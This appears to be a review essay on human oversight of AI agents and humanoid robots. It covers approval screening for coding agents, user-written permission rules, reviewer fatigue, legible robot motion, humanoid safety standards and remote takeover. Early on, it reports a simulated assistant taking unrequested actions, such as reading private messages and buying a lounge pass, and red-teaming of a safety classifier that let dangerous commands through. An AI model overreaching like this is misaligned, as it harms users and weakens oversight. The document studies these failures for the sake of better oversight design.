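Automated screening has the strongest figures, though most come from Anthropic. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those where people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety organisation Apollo Research separately attacked the classifier with invented cases. The share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

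Screening reduces supervisors' awareness because they no longer see most decisions. Michael and Roesner argue that a product must make clear when an AI model is deciding permissions.

Sorting actions by risk is the simplest way to reduce approval requests. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read and search without a check, and also edit files inside the project folder, since developers can undo those edits. Only riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. Fixed limits, such as an account without permission to delete, block an action entirely, so it needs no review.

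Letting people write the rules themselves has worked less well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those an AI model passed on to them, and a third first set its own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

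| Who decided what needed approval | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody; every action did | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The AI model passed all seven unrequested actions on to them, so the failures in that group came from people's approvals. Some of those actions may have been welcome, since nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates were still 32%, 40% and 61%, in the order of the table. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the groups may not be fully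 comparable. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people who set their own rules are better protected.

Batch review lets the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because people can judge related actions better as a group. The 39% rejection rate for plans fits that idea, but nobody has tested whether batches help people catch more dangerous actions. Batching is unsuitable for irreversible actions. An early mistake can also spoil everything after it, which may be why, in a study by Zhou and colleagues (cited by Salerno and colleagues), 48 people preferred to confirm steps along the way rather than only at the end.

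Experiments with AI advice, though not with agents, support making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The developer, for example, might have to name the branches she expects to lose before she sees the agent's list. This stops the agent's suggestion from anchoring her judgement, but it takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. If she had to do it 50 times a day, she would probably type anything to move on, so it makes more sense for a few serious decisions a week.

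Planting errors mainly measures attention, although Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as the signal for a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose tracking whether people approve faster as the day goes on, or stop disagreeing with the agent. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting errors is practical for approval requests, because the software can change the text on the screen to show a dangerous command without running it.

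Mitchell and colleagues point out that all of this is surveillance of the reviewer. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a request open for 30 seconds without reading it. A quick approval may come from an expert who knows the code well. Teams could reduce the harm by reporting results only for the whole group, but then they wouldn't know who needs a rest.

Breaks and rotation have the least direct evidence, although both are cheap and probably sensible. The drop in the share of dangerous commands caught, from 17% to 5%, suggests that rest might help. But even if rest restored people completely, they would catch only about one dangerous command in six.

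### Three months of review work

Most of these remedies aim to protect attention during a session, but people who review AI output for months also need a reason to keep caring about it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every grade and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

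*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. In the course, 159 students used an AI learning assistant for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

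By the first workshop, in week 6, the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter conversations, for example by length | Popular; let tutors choose more interesting cases, though the work stayed repetitive |
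| Share a conversation with other tutors | Popular; created a sense of community |
| Receive comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them sooner and more often |
| Save a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Send a message to the student | Used mainly to correct particular mistakes; students couldn't reply |
| Revise the assistant's instructions using the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |

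After the changes, all but one of the tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covered how well they understood the task and their effect on it. All but one also rated their connection with other people the same or lower, although they praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made them notice what was missing. The ratings can't establish much, because the study had only eight tutors and they used the new interface for about three weeks. The study also didn't measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so it is evidence only of how the work felt to them.

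No interface could have fixed the tutors' lack of an agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the system has to decide what it ought to do. A warehouse worker reviewing recordings of a humanoid's lifts would have the same problem if nobody had told him how close to a colleague the robot may swing a bin.

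## How people nearby read a humanoid robot

A supervisor can check a display, but people who pack boxes beside a humanoid or walk past it usually have to work out what it is doing by looking at it. They need to know enough to stay out of its way and, if they share a task with it, to do their part at the right moment, but they don't need details such as its battery level or its plan for the afternoon.

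| What the packer needs to know | Why a look may not settle it |
|---|---|
| Is it active? | A robot that is standing still may be waiting for a task, paused or stuck on a fault, and could move again at any time. |
| Who controls it? | Its arms look much the same whether software or a person at a distance is moving them. |
| Has it seen her? | Its head may point towards her while its software tracks the bin behind her. |
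| Where will it move? | It may step sideways or backwards without turning first. |
| What is it reaching for? | The start of a reach can look the same for either of two neighbouring bins. |
| Might it fall? | It may look steady until it loses its balance. |

If people nearby know who controls a robot, they know whom to speak to. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* that people near a robot should be able to see who may give it orders, and whether it is acting alone or waiting for approval. Their example is a robot that holds up a patient's leg while a nurse changes a dressing. A doctor, a trainee and a relative may all be talking in the room, and the nurse needs to know whose words the robot will treat as a command. The idea is sensible, but this is a position paper and reports no user test.

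### Why a human shape misleads

A person who has one ability usually has others that go with it. If a man carrying a box looks straight at a packer, he has almost certainly seen her, and he knows that she might step back without warning. A humanoid's face may have no cameras in it, and even a humanoid with good cameras may run software that fails to recognise a person crouching behind a trolley. Most of what the packer has learned from a lifetime of reading people therefore doesn't apply to humanoids.

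The main evidence about humanoids in particular comes from a study group at the engineering organisation IEEE. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the group's report, which draws on 50 survey responses from specialists and laypeople. All but one respondent said that a robot's appearance affects how people communicate with it. The most common view was that a human form leads people to overestimate a robot's senses, movement and reasoning, and to assume that it is more reliable and safer to stand near than anyone has shown. A few respondents said that people underestimate machine-like robots, which is a less dangerous error.

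This evidence shows what people believe about humanoids but doesn't measure how they behave around them. One survey question was how a humanoid's appearance can lead to incorrect assumptions about its capabilities, which presupposes that it does. The concern is still plausible, because someone who thinks the robot is watching out for her has less reason to be careful around it.

The report also includes interviews with 12 people in the United States, none of them engineers. Many wanted humanoids to make eye contact, gesture realistically and respond to emotions, especially in caring roles. These features might make a robot more pleasant to work with, but they would also strengthen the impression that it understands its surroundings. A designer could make this impression less misleading by including only human features that reflect what the robot can do. For instance, a robot that turns its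 head towards people should do so only when its software has detected them.

Training and warning signs can correct some false impressions, but according to the report, the robot's appearance and behaviour will keep reinforcing them. A warehouse also can't train every visitor or delivery driver the way it can train its packers.

### Predictable and legible motion

A robot's movement can show what the robot is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

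Suppose two bins are side by side on a shelf and a robot is reaching for the one on the right. If a packer nearby knows this, she expects the hand to go straight there. If she doesn't, she can't learn much from a straight reach at first, because a reach for the left bin would begin in almost the same way. She could identify the goal much sooner if the hand swung out to the right, but that isn't the movement she would expect if she already knew the goal.

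Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into a score:

legibility = ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after watching the movement up to time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that is larger for earlier moments. A simple choice for *f*(*t*) is the time left before the movement ends. The score is the observer's weighted average confidence in the true goal.

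With only three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1, the two reaches might compare like this:

| Moment | Weight | Straight reach | Curved reach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Late | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.60** | **0.82** |

The straight reach scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.60, and the curved one scores (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0) / 6 = 0.82. The packer is fairly sure of the goal by the last moment either way, so the curved reach scores higher mainly because it gives her a better idea of the goal early, while she still has time to use it.

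To plan such a movement, the robot has to estimate those probabilities. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect the robot to move efficiently, so they give each path a score for whatever observers expect the robot to minimise. They used a score based on squared speed, which is lower for smooth, direct paths. For each possible goal, the robot adds the score of the path so far to the lowest possible score for the rest of the way, then subtracts the lowest possible score for a path from the start to that goal. The result, *d*, measures how much of a detour the movement would be if that were the goal. The probability of each goal is proportional to e^(−*d*) multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. If the two bins seemed equally likely, and *d* is 0.85 greater for the left bin than for the right, the right bin gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)), or about 0.70.

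A program that only maximises this score can keep exaggerating a movement until it looks bizarre. In the formula, an observer always chooses among the listed goals, but a real person may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the movement may become. The formula also can't help much with the middle bin of three, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others.

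In one of their simulations, the legible path ran closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that made the robot's goal clearer. In a warehouse the obstacle could be the packer, so a robot should keep a fixed safe distance from people and choose the clearest path that maintains it.

### What the user tests found

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested the idea with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB or a human arm moving towards one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

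Other participants imagined the movement beforehand and then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable movement got higher ratings for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer, so no single movement could match all their expectations. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to be more careful than a human.

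A second experiment tested how much exaggeration helps, with 320 people watching the dot. Recognition improved as the path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, the most extreme path made people less confident than a moderate one did, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

In the test closest to the packer's situation, 18 people worked beside a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched coloured cups for tea orders while each person collected the matching ingredients (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*). When the cups stood close together, people worked out which one the robot was reaching for 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The type of motion made no difference when the cups were far apart.

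Legible motion did not significantly shorten the total time to finish the order, because people took slightly longer over their own part. Some had guessed correctly but kept looking back to make sure. Twelve of the 18 people preferred legible motion overall, though they felt about equally safe with both kinds.

The experiment also included motion from an ordinary planning program that only had to reach the cup and avoid collisions. People took much longer to interpret this motion than the others, and several saw intentions in its partly random path. One thought the robot was searching, and another said it had "tricked me". The researchers had chosen the least clear of a small set of these paths, so the result probably exaggerates how confusing such programs usually are. Still, it shows that people readily see purpose in movement that has none, even when the robot isn't a humanoid.

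Legible motion is somewhat less efficient because the hand takes a less direct route. Dragan and colleagues gave every movement the same duration, so they didn't measure how much time this adds. As an illustration, if the route of a three-second reach became 20% longer and the hand moved at the same speed, the reach would take an extra 0.6 seconds, which adds up to ten minutes over 1,000 reaches. The extra time could be worthwhile when a packer is waiting to see which bin the robot will reach for, but it is wasted when nobody is there or only one bin is in reach.

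None of these tests used a legged humanoid. A humanoid that swings a heavy bin wide also moves its centre of mass, and may have to take a step to stay upright. Legible motion could be harder for a humanoid than for the robots tested. Later results from other laboratories are mixed. In some studies, simple, direct movements could show intent just as well, depending on how human the robot looked.

### Lights, gaze, sound, speech and projected paths

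When a robot is standing still, the packer has no movement to interpret, and even a clear reach doesn't show her who is controlling the robot. Respondents to the IEEE survey wanted a humanoid to communicate what it is about to do, what state it is in, and what information it has about its surroundings and task. The comparison below suggests that different signals suit different parts of this.

| Signal | Best use | Main weakness |
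|---|---|---|
| Lights | Showing the mode all the time, such as autonomous, remotely driven or faulty | People have to learn the code, and can't see a light on the robot's far side |
| Gaze | Showing which object or person the robot is attending to | People may take a turned head as proof that it has seen them |
| Sound | Getting the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere | Noise masks it, and people stop noticing a constant beep |
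| Speech | Explaining something unusual, such as "I can't lift this" | It is slow, and depends on a shared language |
| Path projected on the floor | Showing where the robot will step or put something down | Bright light, clutter or the robot's own body can hide it |
| Augmented reality | Showing a path or a hidden robot in its actual position | Only people wearing the glasses can see it |

Some of these signals can be too slow. Saying "I am about to step back" takes roughly two seconds, and the robot may already have moved by then. A strip of light on the floor could show the same thing at once. Speech makes more sense before a slow or unusual action, or when the packer asks a question.

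Signals also differ in whether they call for a response. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards and research, and separates information that keeps people aware from information that prompts them to act. A steady light that means "autonomous" keeps people aware, while a horn before the robot steps into an aisle prompts them to act. If the robot sounded the horn for every routine step, people nearby would learn to ignore it, as operators do with needless alarms.

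The hardest thing to signal well is whether the robot has detected someone. A general "sensors on" light doesn't show the packer that the robot has detected her, because the sensors can be working while she stands in a blind spot. A better signal would respond to her in particular, for example with a light on the side where the software has detected a person. An unlit signal should always mean "keep away", so that people also stay back when the lamp is broken.

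If people sometimes drive the robot remotely, the packer also needs to know that the operator sees only what the cameras and other sensors show, so waving at the robot's face may not get anyone's attention.

### Augmented reality compared with a phone

Augmented-reality glasses overlay graphics on the wearer's view, so they can draw a robot's path on the floor or mark its position behind a wall. In theory, this lets people keep track of the robot without looking down at a screen. Qu, Fronk and colleagues tested the idea in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (September 2026). They used a four-legged Unitree Go2 that a researcher steered along a fixed route, so the results apply only indirectly to humanoids.

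Thirty people, 15 with glasses and 15 with a phone, walked through a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The robot went ahead to find tables where the participants had to do a word puzzle. Both displays showed the same information, including the robot's position, its planned path for the next 4.5 metres and the route to the next table. The phone showed this on a map, while the glasses overlaid it on the wearer's view of the room, with a small map in the corner.

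Qu and colleagues tested awareness with SAGAT. They froze the task three times: when a remote-controlled car crossed the person's path, when the person reached an obstacle at head height, and when someone walked in looking at a phone. Each time, participants answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. The questions covered perception, comprehension and projection.

The glasses helped people perceive basic facts about the robot, such as where it was, but did not reliably help them understand what it was doing or predict what it would do next. On questions about the surroundings, the two groups did about equally well at perception, understanding and prediction.

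| Measure | Glasses | Phone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Knew where the robot was at the first pause | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Viewing time on the map | 35% | 65% |
| Viewing time on graphics drawn in the room | 28% | – |
| Viewing time on the physical surroundings | 30% | 29% |

Eye-tracking data from 28 of the participants suggest why. People with glasses spent much less time looking at a map, but they spent nearly all the time they saved looking at the graphics in the room. They looked towards the room more often but didn't spend more time looking at the other things in it.

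The study therefore found neither a clear loss nor a gain in attention to the surroundings when people used the glasses instead of a phone. On a second measure, viewing time was lower with the glasses (33%) than with the phone (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 28 people can't rule out a modest loss. Nobody did the task without a display, so the study can't show how much attention either display took from the room. The headset, which both groups wore for tracking, also narrowed everyone's view.

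The benefit for locating the robot is uncertain. When the researchers analysed the three perception questions about the robot separately, only the first showed a significant difference, and that result would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after a correction for testing three. In the third pause, the robot was close enough to hear, which may have made its position easy to judge with either display. The sound of a humanoid's motors and footsteps could also help people locate it, at least in a quiet room.

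Qu and colleagues recommend using fewer graphics, such as a sign at each turn instead of a continuous line on the floor, though they haven't tested this. Grubert and colleagues note that an ordinary screen can show a robot's mode well, while glasses are better for information tied to a place, such as a path. In the warehouse, glasses might suit a technician who works among several robots all day. The packer would probably be better off with a light on the robot and a clear view of the aisle.

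### Falls and the missing safety standard

Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid can topple even with every joint braked and the power off, so an emergency stop that cuts the power could cause a fall. A bystander used to other industrial machines may wrongly assume that a robot without power is harmless.

The study group's database of more than 160 humanoid models gives an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg. A robot of that height that fell like a uniform plank would reach about 1.6 metres from its feet, or further with its arms stretched out. Released from a five-degree tilt, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds. The packer would have very little time to notice the fall and step clear, so her distance from the robot protects her better than a warning would.

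A robot that saves itself from falling can also hurt someone. It may suddenly step or throw out an arm, and neither movement is part of the task the packer has been watching. Prather and Keller note that safety rules commonly forbid a machine from creating new hazards while it stops, a requirement that is hard to meet when a robot has to keep moving to stop safely.

They also argue that the usual way of measuring safety doesn't suit humanoids. Engineers normally estimate how often a safety system will fail dangerously per hour of use. But a humanoid can fall when every part is working, for example because someone bumps into it on a wet floor. They therefore recommend testing how often a robot keeps or recovers its balance in particular conditions. When the report appeared in September 2025, no published standard test was designed specifically for humanoids.

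Existing safety standards leave a gap for humanoid robots. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for factories and warehouses. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, had sent a committee draft to committee members for consultation. The German standards body, DIN, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard as a German and European one. Work on the text started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How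 Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028.

The draft's stated scope doesn't mention how a robot should signal its intentions to people nearby, though the detailed requirements may. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use these robots. The first part applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator alone controls. It would presumably still cover a warehouse robot that a person takes over only occasionally.

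## Remote supervision and takeover of humanoid robots

A person can take over a warehouse humanoid from outside the warehouse. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 2026 a San Francisco cleaning service called Gatsby had a humanoid clean a US home while an operator in Mexico steered it. Remote operators may move a robot's limbs, set goals for it or wait for it to request help. Operators who control less of the movement themselves can supervise more robots, but they know less about what each one is doing.

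### From moving limbs to answering calls

Fernando Flores, one of Encord's robot pilots, can spend eight hours a day steering robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee. He still spills often, and he deletes the recordings of those attempts because the company wants training data without mistakes.

Remote operation is difficult partly because operators can't feel what the robot is touching or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, according to The Robot Report. Gatsby co-founder Aron Frishberg also named precise hand movements and grasping as the hard parts.

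An operator can avoid much of this by choosing a goal and leaving the movement to the robot. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in virtual reality. Sixteen people collected rocks on a simulated Moon, either by steering a robot arm with a joystick or by looking at a rock and pressing a button to confirm it. With the second method, the arm fetched the rock by itself, and the person chose where to put it by looking at the spot and pressing the button again.

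Setting goals cut the average time per rock from 47.65 to 18.43 seconds, and nearly three quarters of the saving came during grasping. Workload ratings fell from about 33 to 18 out of 100. But when the rock had to go in a precise spot, people with the joystick placed it more accurately and succeeded more often. The simulator supplied the exact position of every rock, so setting goals would probably save less time with a real robot that has to find objects by camera.

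An operator who only sets goals no longer makes small corrections, and so might not notice that a bin is overloaded before the robot's grip fails.

Many companies want to call on a person only when something goes wrong. Encord's co-founder calls this "exception handling", and the company plans to open a centre for it in Hayward, California. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* describes the same approach at Foundation, a humanoid maker, where a remote person steps in when the robot's model mispredicts. Foundation does this mainly to reduce costs, since one fully teleoperated robot working three shifts could need three operators. Each intervention also gives the company data for training the robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, many robotics companies hope to move in stages from full teleoperation to full autonomy.

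An operator who steps in only when a robot requests help misses what happened earlier in the task. He may not know that the robot already tried a shelf twice or changed its grip a minute ago. He also gets less practice at steering, so his skill may fade just when he needs it for the hardest cases.

### Knowing when a person is in control

1X has been fairly open about its use of remote operators for its home humanoid, NEO. According to DroneXL (2025), 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that early buyers must accept operators seeing inside their homes. Owners can schedule an operator for any chore NEO doesn't know, according to The Robot Report. Rings around the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active, and 1X can blur people in the operator's view, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*.

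A coloured light helps a visitor who knows what the colours mean, but it doesn't show who is in control, what that person can see or how much of the work the robot does alone. Accounts at launch differed on how much NEO would do alone. DroneXL wrote that every task required a remote operator, while 1X promised that NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day.

Customers of self-driving vehicles can't easily find out how much people help either. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US senator Edward J. Markey, he asked seven companies in February 2026 how often remote staff step in, and all of them refused to disclose it. A humanoid maker could publish how many times per hour people intervene in each kind of chore, and whether they advise the robot or move it themselves.

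### What the operator sees

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, used a display designed for robots that explore tunnels. The centre shows a three-dimensional map that the robot builds as it moves, marked with its position and planned path. Camera pictures appear at the top right, above errors and the network status. On the left, the operator can set destinations or shut the robot down.

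The cameras and the map each show things the other can miss. A head camera may show a bin in detail but nothing behind the robot. The map includes the aisle behind the robot, but a trolley may have moved there since the last scan. The planned path shows the operator whether the robot is about to step into that aisle.

A humanoid's display also needs to show its joints and balance. If the robot's arms are raised when the warehouse worker takes over, and his own are by his sides, the robot would swing the bin down if it immediately copied his posture. To prevent this, the display could show an outline of the robot's arms, and the system could pass control to him only when his arms match it. The balance outline described earlier would show whether the robot can safely take a step.

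Seeing how confident the robot is in its grasp may help the worker decide where to look, though the confidence labels in earlier experiments did little to help people reject wrong advice. The worker would learn more from a specific warning, such as "left hand may be slipping".

Everything on the operator's screen is also slightly out of date. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds at the self-driving companies that disclosed them. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a robot hand moving at one metre a second is 25 centimetres from where the screen shows it. The display should show how old the picture is. It could also show where the robot probably is now, an approach that He and colleagues trace to early work on remote control.

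### Where operators look

An operator with several robots has to notice which one needs help. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied what draws people's eyes from one robot to another. They filmed a one-armed Stretch 3 robot doing chores or searching a hallway, then paired the videos so that two robots seemed to be working at once. Each robot had three cameras, one on the ceiling, one on its head and one on its gripper. Twelve people, none of them expert operators, each watched eight minutes of video while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The participants then replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained them.

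Zhou and colleagues scored each activity by dividing its share of the shifts towards a robot by its share of the time. For example, if grasping took up 10% of a robot's time and drew 20% of the shifts, it would score 2. Fine arm and hand movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while travelling and standing idle scored below 1.

This is a problem for supervision because a robot that has stopped may be the one that needs help. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to find a new object. Participants also watched more passively when they couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do. These results are another reason for a display to highlight exceptions, including a robot that has stopped unexpectedly.

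Zhou and colleagues hope that designers will eventually adjust robots and displays to each operator's habits. Their study only weakly supports this. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about which actions drew attention was 0.54 to 0.70 among people who watched the same scene, but 0.24 across everyone. Each person saw different clips, so their habits may not explain the differences. They also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. They gave their explanations afterwards, and one person couldn't tell real memories from "fake" ones. Because the robots were only on video, the study can't show whether people would have stepped in at the right time.

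### When operators step in

Jiang and colleagues tested that decision with 27 staff and PhD students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Participants watched a simulated robot with tracks explore four tunnel maps, and could step in once per map by giving it a new destination. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

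| Experience | People | When they stepped in | Area explored afterwards | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Novice | 11 | Earliest | No clear gain over the robot alone | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Nearer the planned failure | More than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Nearer the planned failure | More than the robot alone | 6.8 |

Novices stepped in when the robot paused or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover, and experts were better at pointing it away from the obstacle. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable confidence ratings. Among them, novices were about as confident as experts, although the novices' help made no clear difference. People with some experience were the least confident, perhaps because they knew enough to recognise what they might be missing.

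On one map, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made steady progress until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Few people noticed this mistake, and many had already used their one intervention on something less important.

The evidence is only suggestive. The study had just five experts, and Jiang and colleagues sorted participants into groups afterward, based on the participants' own accounts of their experience. The analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Still, a company could reasonably train new operators to wait a little when a pause is harmless, and to explain why the robot has stopped before redirecting it.

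### The parts of a takeover

Suppose the warehouse worker is watching another robot when a humanoid loses part of its hold on a bin. It stops and calls for help, and he takes over. The times here are invented, but they show how the work adds up:

| Part of the takeover | What the worker does | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Notice the alert | Hears a tone and turns to the right screen | 2 s |
| Find the cause | Sees that the right hand has slipped off the rim | 5 s |
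| Rebuild awareness | Checks the robot's balance, the load and who is in the aisle | 8 s |
| Choose an action | Decides to lower the bin instead of gripping it again | 3 s |
| Stabilise the robot | Matches his arms to the robot's, takes control and lowers the bin | 7 s |

The whole takeover takes 25 seconds. If the robot's left hand can hold the bin for only 10 seconds, the call comes too late for even the best worker to help.

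The operator could save time by skipping the third part, but he might then back the robot into a colleague because the slipping hand has all his attention. A better display would shorten this part without removing it, for example by opening on the slipping hand and marking the colleague's position.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeover come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have had no reason to hurry.

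Drivers took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over when holding a device such as a phone, and about one second less on their second takeover than on their first. They were about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration alert than with a purely visual one, though that figure comes from five or fewer studies. All three findings probably apply to remote operators too. A company could give them an audible alert, keep their hands free and let them practise takeovers before a real one.

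Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean times in the meta-analysis. Because of this variation, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, argue against giving everyone the same fixed time and propose predicting how long a driver will need and adding a buffer. The buffer shouldn't be too long, because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

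A quick takeover can still be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because drivers react fastest in the most dangerous situations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which takeover quality also depended on how well drivers understood the situation.

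These times apply only partly to humanoids. By Liang and colleagues' definition, the time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%, which is before the driver has stabilised the vehicle. A driver also sits in the car, feels it move, looks through the windscreen and doesn't have to keep the car upright. A remote operator may first have to find out which robot sent the request and what it is holding.

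Taking over a humanoid is easier in some ways than taking over a car. A humanoid that has put down its load and is standing steadily can wait much longer than a car in a motorway lane, and remote operators can prepare for takeovers as their main job. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The average may be so short because many of those drivers were already watching the road. The simulator average is therefore a useful warning that people need seconds to respond, but a poor estimate of how long a humanoid takeover will last.

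### What has to stay on board

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.5 metres from a packer and moving towards her at 1 metre a second, so it will reach her in 0.5 seconds. If the picture and the stop command take a total of 0.2 seconds to transmit, and the operator takes 1 second to react, the command arrives after 1.2 seconds. That is 0.7 seconds too late, and the hand would still need time to stop.

Even with a perfect connection, the operator would still be half a second late. From the same distance, the hand would have to move slower than about 0.4 metres a second for the command to arrive before the hand touched the packer. The robot therefore has to detect the packer and stop the hand by itself.

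A remote person also can't react fast enough to keep a humanoid balanced. Nguyen and colleagues cite Helix, the control software in Figure's humanoids, which plans slowly but controls the joints about a thousand times a second. A remote person can safely decide which bin the robot should move next, because a late answer only delays the work.

### Advice instead of control

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, avoids most takeovers by leaving the car in control. Its remote agents don't watch cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question, and an agent answers or suggests a path. The car can reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Outsiders can't tell how busy the agents are without knowing how often the cars ask for help.

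If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026). Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars resolve most of their questions before a human agent replies. Its agents can use a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February they had used it only in training. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

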